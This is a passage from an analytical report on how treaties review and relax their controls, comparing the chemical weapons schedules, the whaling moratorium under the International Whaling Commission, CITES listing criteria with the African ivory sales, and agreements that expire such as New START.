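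The procedure's weakness is that it relies on governments to propose changes. Those that know of a new agent may want to keep it secret, and the Board can recommend that governments consider a change but cannot put one on the agenda. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, requires its parties to reassess its controls at least every four years. A similar rule for the schedules might have forced governments to discuss Novichoks earlier, though it could not have made them share their intelligence.

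Faster updates would not have closed every gap. In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with another Novichok-type agent, which combined features of two of the new entries but fell under neither. In April of that year, Costanzi and Koblentz had warned that one entry covered only a single chemical and should be widened to include that chemical's whole family.

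The general-purpose criterion still applied to the unlisted agent. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia, under the treaty, to explain the poisoning. Russia sent a long set of documents that did not answer their questions. The states could have gone further and requested a challenge inspection, which allows inspectors to visit a suspected site at short notice. Kelle doubts that an inspection would have proved who was responsible.

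Navalny survived that attack and died in a Russian prison in 2024. According to Lawless, in *Russia poisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny with dart frog toxin*, five European governments said in February 2026 that they had found epibatidine, a poison from South American frogs, in samples from his body, and they reported Russia to the OPCW. Epibatidine is not on the schedules either, since the only toxins they name are ricin and saxitoxin, but the governments still alleged a breach of the treaty.

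### The risk in publishing a list

A public list of the most dangerous chemicals might also help someone who wants to make them. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Western governments kept Novichoks out of the negotiations in the 1990s, both to protect their intelligence sources and to avoid spreading knowledge of a new class of nerve agents.

Secrecy also had drawbacks. The OPCW could not require states to declare the agents, and in 2018 the Board could find no reliable public data on how toxic they were. Information got out anyway when a former Soviet weapons chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, published structures in a book about a decade before the parties listed the agents. Longer secrecy would have done little to stop a state that already had the agents, although it might have kept some details from less capable groups.

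The wording of an entry affects how much it reveals. An entry for a broad family of chemicals gives inspectors wide coverage without showing which of its billions of members would work best as weapons. It may also cover fairly harmless chemicals, a complaint Russia made about the joint proposal. An entry for a single chemical avoids covering harmless ones, but it identifies a particular danger and leaves close relatives unlisted. The 2019 additions include both kinds of entry. Software that predicts toxicity could weaken the protection that broad wording gives, because a user might be able to search a family for its most dangerous members.

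## The whaling moratorium and its review due by 1990

A fixed date for reviewing the chemical weapons schedules might have made governments discuss Novichoks sooner, but a review date does not oblige them to change a rule. In 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero and agreed to consider other limits by 1990. Their scientists then devised a cautious method for calculating limits, which the commission accepted in 1994. The commission's limit is still zero, and the three countries that hunt whales commercially (Norway, Iceland and Japan) set their own quotas.

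### How the commission changes its rules

Whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, and nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC69)* (2024). The commission's founders wanted to prevent overhunting but not to end whaling. Their stated aim in the treaty's preamble, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), was to conserve whale stocks "and thus make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry".

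The detailed rules on species, seasons, areas and numbers are in a Schedule, which members can amend by a three-quarters majority of the votes cast, without ratification. Amendments must be "based on scientific findings", and members must consider the interests of the whaling industry and its customers.

A government has 90 days to object to an amendment. An objection delays the amendment for everyone by at least another 90 days, so that other governments can object too. The amendment then binds all the members that have not objected. A whaling country can therefore reject a limit, keep its seat and still vote on the limits for everyone else. Members of the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention have no such opt-out.

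Under Article VIII, a government can also license its nationals to kill whales for scientific research. It decides how many they may take, and the convention's other rules do not apply to these catches.

### The vote of 1982

In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. Papers Past's *Whaling to continue* reports that the International Whaling Commission's 14 members rejected the idea by six votes to four, with four abstentions. The commission preferred to regulate each stock separately, and in the mid-1970s it adopted a procedure that banned whaling only on stocks that scientists had found depleted.

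Scientists often lacked the data to tell whether a whale stock was shrinking, and the commission's procedure allowed whaling to continue in such cases. In Ocean Sentry's *Dealing in Whales*, Sidney Holt, a marine biologist who campaigned against whaling, gives the example of the minke whales that Norway hunted in the north-east Atlantic. Scientists could detect no trend in their numbers, so the commission treated the stock as stable and set the limit at the average of earlier catches, 1,790 whales. Better data later showed that the stock had been shrinking by nearly 2 per cent a year. In 1985 the commission's Scientific Committee concluded that whaling had reduced it to between 20 and 30 per cent of its original size.

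By 1982 many more countries had joined the commission. Any state can join by notifying the United States government, whether or not it has ever hunted whales. Reuters (1982) reported that on 23 July, in Brighton, England, members voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to end commercial whaling, against strong opposition from Japan and the Soviet Union. Abstentions do not count towards the required three-quarters majority, so supporters needed 24 of the 32 votes and had one to spare.

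The commission sent governments its *Amendments to the Schedule* (1982) on 6 August. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. The ban took effect for the other members on 3 February 1983, though whalers had until the 1985/86 season to stop.

The ban, in paragraph 10(e) of the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018), sets commercial catch limits for all whale stocks at zero for the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". Members would keep it under review, "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, the commission would fully assess the ban's effects on whale stocks and "consider modification of this provision" and setting other limits.

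The ban had no end date, though members had to review it by 1990. They did not specify what scientific finding would justify a new limit, or what would happen if they considered one and disagreed.

### A catch limit that allows for uncertainty

The Scientific Committee began a review of the main whale stocks. It also spent more than eight years on a new way of setting catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure (RMP), so the work overran. Gambell (1992), then the commission's secretary, admitted in *Whither Whaling?* that the 1990 deadline "has come and gone".

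The RMP had three aims: to keep whaling from depleting a stock below a chosen level, to keep limits stable from year to year, and to allow the largest catch that could continue indefinitely. The calculation works as follows:

1. Scientists enter the number of whales caught from the stock in each past year, and estimates of the stock's size from surveys, with their margins of error.
2. A computer runs a simple model of the stock under many different assumptions about how fast the whales breed, how far whaling has reduced them and how wrong the surveys might be. It gives more weight to assumptions that fit the data.
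3. For each set of assumptions, the computer works out a catch limit. The limit is zero if the stock is below 54 per cent of its size before whaling. Above that level, it is three times the stock's productivity, multiplied by the current number of whales and by the margin above 54 per cent.
4. The computer ranks these limits from lowest to highest and takes the one about 41 per cent of the way up, counting by weight.

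Suppose a stock once had 12,500 whales and its productivity is 2 per cent a year. If it now has 10,000 whales, or 80 per cent of its original size, the limit in the third step is 3 × 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.26, or 156 whales. With 7,500 whales, or 60 per cent, the limit falls to 27, and with 6,000 it is zero.

The fourth step allows for uncertainty. If the surveys are so poor that there is, say, a 45 per cent chance that the stock is below the threshold, the limit is zero, even though the stock is probably above it. After eight years without a new survey, the limit also falls each year by a fifth of its original value until it reaches zero. Countries that want to hunt therefore have a reason to pay for surveys, whereas poor data had helped the whalers under the old procedure.

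The scientists tested the RMP on simulated whale stocks, including cases with false catch records and environmental disasters. Doug Butterworth, an expert on fisheries management, said that almost every fishery in the world would have to close if the same standard applied to fish. Morishita, a Japanese fisheries scientist who later chaired the commission, reports this remark in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (2013), but thinks that some minke whale stocks would still meet the standard.

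In 1993 the Scientific Committee unanimously recommended the finished Revised Management Procedure (RMP), but the commission did not adopt it. The committee's British chair, Philip Hammond, resigned, asking what point there was in having such a committee if the commission treated its unanimous advice "with such contempt". The commission accepted the RMP the following year but did not use it to set catch limits, because members wanted an inspection system first.

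### Twelve years of talks about inspection

Even a cautious limit is of little use without inspectors, because whalers can secretly exceed it. Soviet fleets had killed about 180,000 whales that they never reported. In 1994 the commission set up a working group to design the Revised Management Scheme, which would combine the RMP with observers and other checks.

According to the International Whaling Commission's history of the talks, governments disagreed about how many international observers to put on ships, how to track vessels, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who should pay. In 2004 the chair, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a package under which the ban would lapse on a fixed date. For an initial period of perhaps five years, whaling would be allowed only in national waters. Some governments called the checks too weak, and some objected to linking an inspection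 scheme to the end of the ban.

In 2005 Japan proposed its own scheme, which would also have lifted the ban. It needed a three-quarters majority but failed, with 23 votes in favour and 29 against. The working group confirmed in 2006 that it had reached an impasse.

Morishita blames the countries that opposed whaling, writing that in more than 40 meetings they answered each concession with a new condition. Those countries replied that the whaling states had resisted international observers and refused to pay for enforcement. Both accounts may be partly true. Either way, a government content with a limit of zero had little reason to compromise, because the limit would stay at zero if the talks failed.

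The table compares the terms of paragraph 10(e) with what members did.

| What members undertook in 1982 | What they did |
|---|---|
| To set commercial catch limits at zero from 1985/86 | They did, and the limits still bind every member without a valid objection or reservation |
| To keep the ban under review, using the best scientific advice | The scientists kept assessing stocks, but the commission has never set a commercial limit with the method they recommended |
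| To make a comprehensive assessment by 1990 | The scientists missed the deadline, though by 1992 they had assessed the most important stocks |
| To consider other limits by 1990 | Members missed this deadline too, but have since debated and rejected several proposals |

Members broke their promise about the timetable, and arguably the spirit of that promise, but they had never promised to set a catch limit above zero.

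### Why the limit is still zero

Adopting the ban took three quarters of the votes, and lifting it requires the same majority, so just over a quarter of the votes is enough to keep it. At the 2024 meeting, 57 members had voting rights. If all of them had voted for or against lifting the ban, 15 could have blocked the change.

The convention requires amendments to the Schedule to be based on scientific findings, but this does not help the whaling countries much either. A government that votes against changing the Schedule does not have to give any reason, scientific or otherwise.

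The members' main votes on the subject since 1982 show how little a simple majority can achieve.

| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Zero catch limits | 25 | 7 | 5 | Adopted |
| 2005 | Japan's inspection scheme, ending the ban | 23 | 29 | 5 | Rejected |
| 2006 | Declaration that the ban is no longer necessary | 33 | 32 | 1 | Adopted, not binding |
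| 2018 | Declaration that the ban should stay | 40 | 27 | 4 | Adopted, not binding |
| 2018 | Japan's plan to allow whaling on abundant stocks | 27 | 41 | 2 | Rejected |
| 2024 | Resolution supporting the ban | 37 | 12 | 8 | Adopted, not binding |
| 2024 | New whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic | 40 | 14 | 3 | Rejected |

At St Kitts in 2006, the whaling countries and their allies won, by a single vote, a declaration that described the ban as a temporary measure that was "no longer necessary". Some opponents called the declaration invalid because they did not recognise Iceland as a member. It had no legal effect, since only an amendment to the Schedule can change the ban.

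The three-quarters rule also obstructs governments that want more protection for whales. The proposal for a South Atlantic sanctuary would have passed in 2024 if one of its 14 opponents had abstained. Norway called the sanctuary redundant because the ban already covered the area.

Antigua and Barbuda introduced a resolution in 2024 aimed at lifting the ban, arguing that members had never completed the promised review. It withdrew the text for lack of consensus and brought another to the next meeting, in Hobart, Australia, from 27 September to 2 October 2026. Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo co-sponsored the new draft. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew it on the last day. The proposal for a South Atlantic sanctuary failed again at the same meeting.

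The ban would probably have lapsed if members had agreed in 1982 that it would end in 1990 unless three quarters voted to extend it for a fixed period, with the same vote required for each later extension. In 2005 the 29 governments that voted against ending the ban were only 56 per cent of those voting, well short of the three quarters needed to renew it.

The commission's two existing sanctuaries also have reviews that do not require a decision. Members had to review the Indian Ocean sanctuary in 2002, when they agreed to continue it and did not discuss whether to set another review date. They review the Southern Ocean sanctuary, created in 1994, every ten years. For the first review, in 2004, outside experts found the sanctuary "not ecologically justified" and recommended measurable goals and a management plan. The sanctuary stayed in force, and the latest review concluded that it was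 meeting its objective.

### The countries that went on whaling

Norway never withdrew its objection, so the ban does not bind it. It paused commercial whaling after the 1987 season, resumed in 1993 and killed 581 minke whales in 2022. It sets its own quotas with a version of the RMP that lowers the long-run target for a stock from the commission's 72 per cent of original size to 60 per cent. The lower target helps explain a complaint by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, in *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* that Norway and Iceland hunt at "less conservative" levels than the commission accepts.

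Iceland did not object in 1982, and by the time it wanted to, the deadline had passed. It left the commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to paragraph 10(e) that had much the same effect as a late objection. It promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while the inspection talks were making progress. The talks broke down in 2006, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling that year. Eighteen governments have formally objected to its reservation. Its whalers killed 148 fin whales in 2022.

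Japan withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It ended its objection for whaling on the high seas in May 1987, then planned to use the exception for science to catch 300 Antarctic minke whales the next season. Members voted 19 to 6 to urge it to stop, in a postal ballot that The Press' *Whaling ballot* (1988) describes as the commission's first. The vote was not binding, and the hunt continued for three decades.

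Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2014 that the research aims of Japan's Antarctic programme did not justify the number of whales it killed. Japan stopped that programme and began a smaller one the following year.

After losing the 2018 vote, Japan gave notice that it would leave the commission. It left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. Its planned catch fell from 637 whales a year under its last research programmes to 383 in 2020, and it stopped hunting in the Antarctic. But the remaining members lost what influence they had over Japan. In 2024 Japan resumed hunting fin whales in the North Pacific. Britain pointed out that the commission's scientists had last assessed that stock in 1975.

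More than 45,000 whales have been killed since 1986, according to Jennifer D. (2026) in *IWC70 Hobart 2026*. That averages about 1,100 a year, less than 2 per cent of the annual catch in the 1960s. But most of the decline came before the ban, because whalers ran out of large whales and the commission tightened its limits.

The commission's chair and vice-chair proposed a compromise that could have brought the remaining hunts back under its control (International Whaling Commission, 2010). It would have kept paragraph 10(e) but accepted some whaling for ten years in exchange for smaller catches. Members could not agree on it. Japan said the main obstacle was a demand that it end its Antarctic hunt. Morishita thinks many governments preferred condemning an uncontrolled hunt to approving a smaller one.

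### A broken promise or a lawful precaution?

The records of the debates support the view that the ban was meant to be temporary. Morishita quotes the British delegation as saying in 1981 that "what we had in mind is a moratorium and not a permanent ban". In 1982 the Seychelles, which had proposed the zero limits, presented them as catch limits and not a ban. Even Holt agreed that the moratorium was "never intended to be permanent". He thought members had wanted to see stocks recover and a better management procedure adopted, and that both conditions had been partly met by 2010.

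On this view, governments asked for better science, received it, and then objected to whaling on other grounds. By 1992 Gambell was reporting concerns about cruelty and a growing belief that whales were worth at least as much alive as dead. These are serious moral arguments, but they can't be settled by surveying whale stocks. They also fit badly with a treaty whose stated purposes include developing the whaling industry. A whaling country that accepted the ban because it expected a scientific review had reason to feel cheated.

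One argument for the other view is that members promised to consider new limits and did so, and that nothing in the convention obliges a government to vote for one. Britain had named killing methods as a condition for resuming whaling as early as 1979, so that concern was not new. The history of false reporting gave governments a practical reason to insist on inspection. Opponents of lifting the ban can also point to threats that have grown since 1982, including climate change, fishing nets and collisions with ships.

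The moratorium's own effect on whales is harder to judge. The commission had already banned the hunting of humpbacks in the southern hemisphere in 1963, so their recovery began under an older rule. Around 50,000 humpbacks now migrate to Antarctic feeding grounds each year, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). OceanCare's *IWC70*, a statement by a Swiss campaign group, cites the recovery of some populations as proof that the moratorium worked. It probably did most for the species that whalers were still hunting in the 1980s, such as minke and Bryde's whales.

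The defenders of the ban have the better legal case, since they kept to the wording of paragraph 10(e). The whaling countries' complaint about trust is stronger than their legal argument, because governments may be less willing to accept another temporary ban if one can become permanent without a new decision.

### A review with an outcome attached

The commission has since written a better review clause, for hunting by Indigenous communities in places such as Alaska and Greenland. The ban does not cover these hunts, but they have catch limits. These limits used to expire every few years, like the Antarctic krill rule, and renewing them required three quarters of the votes. In 2012 members refused to approve Greenland's limits.

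In 2018 members made renewal the default for these catch limits. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the amendment passed by 58 votes to 7, with five abstentions. From 2026, each stock's limits continue for another six years if the Scientific Committee advises that they will not harm the stock, no country that hunts it asks for a change, and the commission finds that the hunt is continuing as before. In 2024 members agreed, by consensus and without debate, that all the conditions had been met.

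Members could have attached a similar outcome to paragraph 10(e). For example, a limit calculated by the scientists could have taken effect once inspectors were in place, unless three quarters of the members voted against it. Members could also have relaxed the ban one stock at a time, much as members of CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, relax controls in steps. But such a clause might have kept the ban from passing. The ban's supporters had only one vote to spare in 1982, and a promise only to "consider" other limits allowed both governments that wanted a pause and those that wanted a permanent end to whaling to vote for the same text.

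## CITES: listing species by criteria and relaxing controls in steps

The members of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, have written down what evidence justifies restricting trade in a species and further conditions for relaxing the restriction, whereas the whaling commission's members never agreed on what evidence would justify ending their moratorium. CITES members still decide each case by vote, so a species can arguably meet the conditions for relaxing trade restrictions and stay under strict control.

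### Three lists and a two-thirds vote

The *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (CITES, 1973) took effect in 1975 and has 185 parties. It sorts species into three lists called Appendices. Appendix I is for species in danger of extinction that trade affects or might affect. A country may not import them for mainly commercial purposes, which rules out ordinary trade in wild specimens. Appendix II is for species that could become endangered without trade controls, and for species that customs officers might confuse with them. Companies may trade these only if the exporting country issues a permit, after its scientists advise that the export will not harm the species' survival. Any country can add one of its own protected species to Appendix III without a vote, to get other countries' help in controlling the trade.

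Members hold a conference every two or three years, and any member can propose a change to Appendix I or II at least 150 days beforehand. A change needs two thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, and takes effect without ratification 90 days after the conference. Between conferences, members can also change the lists by post if no member objects. If one does, the proposal goes to a postal vote in which at least half the members must take part.

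During the 90 days, a member can enter a reservation on a species. Other members must then treat it as a non-member for trade in that species until it withdraws the reservation. States can also enter reservations on particular species when they join.

Members can attach conditions to an Appendix II listing, such as an export quota. A quota of zero for wild specimens is almost as strict as an Appendix I listing.

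### What counts as endangered

By 1992 members had concluded that their original criteria, from 1976, were not an adequate basis for changing the lists, according to CITES's *Explanation of the Proposed Amendments to Resolution Conf. 9.24*. They adopted new ones in 1994 and have revised them several times. The 2013 version, CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)*, contains three biological tests for Appendix I. A species that trade affects or might affect has to meet only one of them:

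- The wild population is small and has a further weakness, such as falling numbers or very small subpopulations.
- The species lives in a restricted area and has a further weakness, such as a shrinking or fragmented habitat.
- The wild population has declined markedly, or scientists can infer or project such a decline, for example from the rate of hunting.

The resolution also gives numerical guidelines. A long-term decline counts as marked if the population has fallen to between 5 and 30 per cent of its original level, depending on the species' biology. A recent decline counts as marked if the population has fallen by at least half in ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. For some slow-breeding species, a population of fewer than 5,000 animals counts as small.

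For commercially exploited fish and other aquatic species, the long-term range is narrower, at 5 to 20 per cent. If two such species each once numbered a million, the guideline would be 150,000 to 200,000 animals for a slow breeder and 50,000 to 100,000 for a fast breeder, which can recover from a lower level. The resolution presents all these figures as examples, since no single number could suit every plant and animal. Compared with a fixed threshold, this makes the criteria more accurate but leaves more room for argument.

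When the evidence is uncertain, members must act "in the best interest of the conservation of the species" and choose measures in proportion to the risk. This does not always mean keeping a ban, because a government may argue that its animals are safer if it can sell some products and spend the money on rangers.

The resolution is clearer about who must produce the evidence. Members can put a species in Appendix I because of a decline that scientists have only inferred or projected, but to move it out, they need enough data to show that it no longer meets any of the tests. A poorly studied species can therefore enter Appendix I more easily than it can leave.

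The most recent conference, held in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in November and December 2025, seems to have left the criteria unchanged. Britain proposed a study of how members apply the rule on lookalike species, but the vote of 79 to 40 in favour was one short of the required two thirds, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025). A legal database's entry for the resolution, CITES's *Criterios para enmendar los Apéndices I y II* (1994), still lists the 2016 conference's version as active.

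### Relaxing a control in stages

An annex to the resolution, Annex 4, sets out precautions for relaxing controls:

1. A species cannot leave Appendix I directly. It must first move to Appendix II, where members monitor the effects of trade for at least two intervals between conferences.
2. To move to Appendix II, a species must no longer meet the biological tests for Appendix I, and one of three safeguards must apply. Either there is no demand for it and the move would not endanger another Appendix I species, or the conference is satisfied with how the countries concerned manage the species and enforce the rules, or the proposal includes an export quota or similar measure with effective enforcement. Members can also approve a move for ranching, which means rearing animals taken from the wild.
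3. A country with a reservation on a species cannot propose moving it to Appendix II unless it agrees to withdraw the reservation within 90 days of the decision.
4. If members set an export quota for a limited period, it falls to zero at the end of that period and stays there until they set a new one.
5. If a country breaks the terms of a quota and the treaty's secretariat cannot resolve the problem, a committee of members can recommend that everyone suspend trade in listed species with that country. It can also ask Switzerland, which keeps the treaty's official records, to propose returning the population to Appendix I.
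6. A species should not leave Appendix II if it would probably qualify for listing again within five to ten years. It should also stay if a review of harmful trade has recently led to recommendations for improving its condition.

The two monitoring intervals usually add four to six years. In Samarkand, for example, members moved the Guadalupe fur seal to Appendix II. The next conference is in Panama in 2028, so members could not remove the seal from the lists until the conference after that, in about 2031. If trade proved harmful before then, permits would still be in use and officials would have records of what had crossed their borders.

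The rule on reservations makes it harder for a country to exempt itself from a control and then try to weaken it for everyone. In the whaling commission, Norway can ignore the moratorium and still propose ending it. A CITES member with a similar exemption would have to give it up to make such a proposal, although it could still vote for another country's.

A time-limited quota works like the expiring exemptions in the ozone treaty. When it expires, the exporting country needs two thirds of the votes to continue trading, whereas under a permanent quota, opponents of the trade would need two thirds to stop it.

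Returning a population to Appendix I is harder than ending a temporary quota, because the committee can only start the process and two thirds of the voting members must then agree. The recommendation to suspend trade is quicker, but members must carry it out themselves. The annex therefore gives the best protection when a relaxation has an end date, because the restriction returns even if members cannot agree that something has gone wrong.

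### What members decided in Samarkand

The table shows the main proposals to relax controls at the 2025 conference. Parties voted on them in committee before the full conference made the final decision.

| Proposal | Votes for, against and abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move the Guadalupe fur seal from Appendix I to II | No vote reported | Adopted |
| Take the bontebok, a South African antelope, off Appendix II | No vote reported | Adopted |
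| End the zero export quota for Kazakhstan's saiga antelope | No vote reported | Adopted with extra safeguards |
| Move Parlatore's podocarp, a South American conifer, from Appendix I to II | 69, 38, 18 | Rejected in committee, then adopted with a zero quota for commercial trade in wild specimens |
| Move the peregrine falcon from Appendix I to II | 61, 74, 7 | Rejected |
| Take giraffes in eight southern African countries off Appendix II | No vote reported | Rejected |
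| Let Namibia sell its ivory stocks | 22, 81, 14 | Rejected |
| Allow limited trade in Namibia's southern white rhinos and their horn | 31, 70, 18 | Rejected |
| Move Namibia's black rhinos from Appendix I to II and allow horn sales | 28, 80, 9 | Rejected |

The fur seal and bontebok decisions followed the criteria most clearly. In both cases, the country where the animals live asked for the change and reported that the population had recovered, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin records no opposition. Members also removed the Caribbean monk seal directly from Appendix I, but only because it is probably extinct.

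Kazakhstan's saiga population had grown from 21,000 in 2003 to nearly 4 million in 2025. Mongolia still opposed reopening the trade, because smugglers might pass off horns from its much weaker population as Kazakh. Kazakhstan negotiated more safeguards with the United States, the European Union and Britain, and the conference accepted them. Members also agreed on rules for checking where horns came from, and urged trading countries to register their stockpiles and label horns.

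Rejecting the giraffe proposal was also consistent with the criteria. Opponents worried about enforcement, and the resolution advises against listing only some populations of a species. A customs officer cannot easily tell which country a piece of giraffe bone or skin came from.

The peregrine falcon is the clearest case in which supporters of a change thought that members had ignored the criteria. Canada, backed by Britain, China, Kuwait and others, argued that the bird no longer met the biological tests for Appendix I. BirdLife International, a conservation group, noted that the data still classed it as of least concern worldwide. Canada even accepted a zero quota for commercial trade in wild birds. The European Union, Argentina and others replied that there was not enough global data. The resolution requires sufficient data before a species leaves Appendix I, so they had a legal basis,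 but the same argument could keep almost any widespread species there indefinitely.

Other governments complained instead that members had tightened controls without enough evidence. Japan and China said there was no scientific case for moving the oceanic whitetip shark to Appendix I, but lost by 110 votes to 22. Canada objected that a zero quota for giant guitarfishes, a group of rays, would in effect put them in Appendix I, but the quota passed by 105 votes to 23. Members at first rejected Tajikistan's proposal to list the striped hyena in Appendix I, partly because some of the evidence was available only in Russian. They put the hyena in Appendix II after more of them had looked at the data.

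Members decided on 34 proposals to tighten controls and adopted 31, some in a weaker form. They adopted five of the 13 proposals to relax controls. These figures suggest that a country needs a stronger case to relax a control than to add one, but they do not measure bias, since the proposals differed greatly in merit and three of the failures concerned ivory and rhino horn.

The two-thirds rule explains little of this difference. Wherever the bulletin gives a vote on a relaxation that ultimately failed, the proposal lacked even a simple majority. Three proposals won a majority in committee but less than two thirds, and two of these would have tightened controls. All three passed later, after their supporters had weakened them or added conditions. The rule seems to have done more to encourage compromise on such proposals than to protect existing bans.

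### African elephants, from the ban to the sales

In 1989 members moved the African elephant to Appendix I, which banned the international ivory trade. CITES's *Consideration of proposals for the transfer of African elephant populations* later acknowledged that some countries' herds may not have met the criteria at the time. Members also provided for a panel of experts to examine any proposal to move a population back to Appendix II. The panel had to check the number of elephants, the anti-poaching work, and whether the country could keep smuggled ivory out of its legal stocks.

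The ban seems to have helped at first. *Systematic review of the impact of restrictive wildlife trade measures* describes wide agreement that it suppressed important markets and slowed poaching, though some regions benefited much more than others.

In 1997 Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe persuaded the other members to move their elephants to Appendix II. *Global Trends and Factors Associated with the Illegal Killing of Elephants* reports that the three countries described their herds as healthy and well managed, and argued that limited ivory sales would pay for conservation and help local people. Members moved South Africa's elephants to Appendix II as well in 2000.

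With the transfers, members approved a single sale of ivory from Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe to Japan, which took place in 1999, but they did not reopen the ivory trade in general. Nobody could measure the sale's effect, because no international system had recorded poaching beforehand. Members then created one, known as MIKE, with sites across Africa and Asia.

A second sale took longer to arrange. Members approved it in principle in 2002. The committee that had to accept the buyers split six to six on China in 2007, then accepted it in July 2008. That autumn China bought 62 tonnes and Japan 45 tonnes from the three earlier sellers and South Africa, all from government stocks. As part of the deal, the four sellers could not propose further ivory sales for nine years.

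Supporters expected legal ivory to take customers away from poachers, while opponents feared that it would help smugglers pass off their ivory as legal and make ivory respectable again. Under China's system of identity cards for ivory carvings, for example, some dealers sold a carving without its card and kept the card to legitimise another made from smuggled ivory.

### Did the 2008 sale increase poaching?

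In *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, Hsiang and Sekar (2016) used MIKE's records to test these predictions. They measured the share of dead elephants at each site that had been killed illegally. If rangers find 20 carcasses and poachers killed seven of the animals, the share is 0.35. A share is more reliable than a count because rangers who search harder find more carcasses of every kind.

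The two researchers used data from 2003 to 2013 to compare 77 sites in 38 countries before and after the sale was announced, allowing for lasting differences between sites and for trends over time. The average share of elephant deaths caused by poaching had been 0.34 before the sale and rose by 0.13 in 2008. Using the average number of other deaths at each site, they estimated that poachers killed about 7.0 elephants per site in 2007 and 11.6 in 2008, an increase of about 66 per cent. Ivory smuggling out of Africa also rose, by an estimated 71 per cent.

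Their method assumes that nothing else changed abruptly at the same time. They found no similar jump in natural elephant deaths, Chinese purchases of gold and diamonds, or the available figures on the poaching of other animals. But because ivory is traded worldwide, they had no unaffected group of elephants for comparison.

In *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016), CITES's own advisers rejected the result. They said that poaching had been climbing steadily since 2006, with no jump in 2008. They objected that Hsiang and Sekar gave a site with a few carcasses as much weight as one with hundreds. They also named other possible causes, including the financial crisis, cheaper shipping and the nine-year halt to new proposals.

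In a reply, *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* (2016), Hsiang and Sekar weighted each site by its average number of carcasses and found a jump of 0.128 instead of 0.129. They rejected weighting by each year's count because years with more poaching produce more carcasses and would therefore count for more. They pointed out that shipping costs fell in 2009, too late to explain the change, and that members had agreed to the nine-year halt in 2007. They described the sale as a trigger but not the only cause.

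The economists Do, Levchenko and Ma found a different weakness in *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*. They divided the sites by size and found the jump only at the small ones, although seven large sites accounted for more than half the poached elephants in the data. At a site with three carcasses, reclassifying one death can double the share recorded as poached from a third to two thirds. They calculated that the jump would no longer be statistically significant if rangers had wrongly recorded only seven deaths as poaching in 2008, out of nearly 1,000 carcasses. A large grant for training rangers may also have changed how they classified deaths at about that time.

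Do and colleagues also found no marked change in the price of raw ivory in 2008, although they would expect more elephants to be killed only if poachers could earn more. This is weaker evidence against a rise in poaching than it seems, because legal sales could both attract buyers, which raises the price, and make smuggling cheaper, which lowers it. The price might then hardly move even as poaching grows.

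The size of the jump therefore depends on a few uncertain records, and its cause is even less certain. Rhino poaching also surged from 2007, under a complete ban on trade in horn, so such a surge can happen without a legal sale. *African elephant poaching rates correlate with local poverty, national corruption* links poaching to local conditions as well as to demand. However, none of these analyses found the lasting fall in poaching that supporters of the sale had predicted. Africa's savannah elephants declined by 30 per cent between 2007 and 2015, according to *State-space models reveal a continuing elephant poaching problem in most of Africa*.

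Because the evidence is mixed, the outcome depends largely on which side has to prove its case. Countries that fear smuggling want proof that a sale is safe, while those with growing herds want sales allowed unless they are shown to be dangerous. Annex 4 favours the first group, and members have allowed no sale since 2008. They refused requests from Tanzania and Zambia in 2010, and memories of the 2008 sale counted against Namibia in Samarkand.

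Namibia's defeat on ivory had little to do with biology, since its elephants were already in Appendix II. Kenya, Benin, Niger and other African countries objected that legal sales would revive demand and endanger weaker herds elsewhere. Namibia's supporters said this punished success, because a country that had protected its elephants could not earn the money to keep protecting them. Both arguments have force. A government can improve its own herds and enforcement, but it can do little about poaching in other countries, so it may never satisfy the objecting countries however well it performs.

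The saiga trade may provide better evidence than the 1999 sale, because this time the countries involved know before trade resumes what they are supposed to measure. Members have urged the countries where saiga live to assess how the trade affects wild herds and to report on how they use the income for conservation.

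## Agreements that expire: the Antarctic krill rule, New START and the Iran nuclear deal

When a temporary CITES quota expires, a permission to trade ends, but most sunset clauses end a restriction. An Antarctic fishing restriction lapsed in 2024, and the last limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained both kinds of expiry.

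### Why negotiators set an end date

An end date makes governments take a decision they might otherwise put off, as the whaling commission's members put off theirs when their 1990 review fell due. Supporters of a rule that is about to expire have to present current evidence for it, and a rule that nobody can still justify lapses without anyone having to gather the votes to repeal it.

A limited term also makes an agreement easier to sign. A government that worries that a limit might turn out to be a mistake risks less by accepting it for ten years than permanently. It also keeps some bargaining power for when the agreement comes up for renewal. The states without nuclear weapons gave up that power when they agreed to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995.

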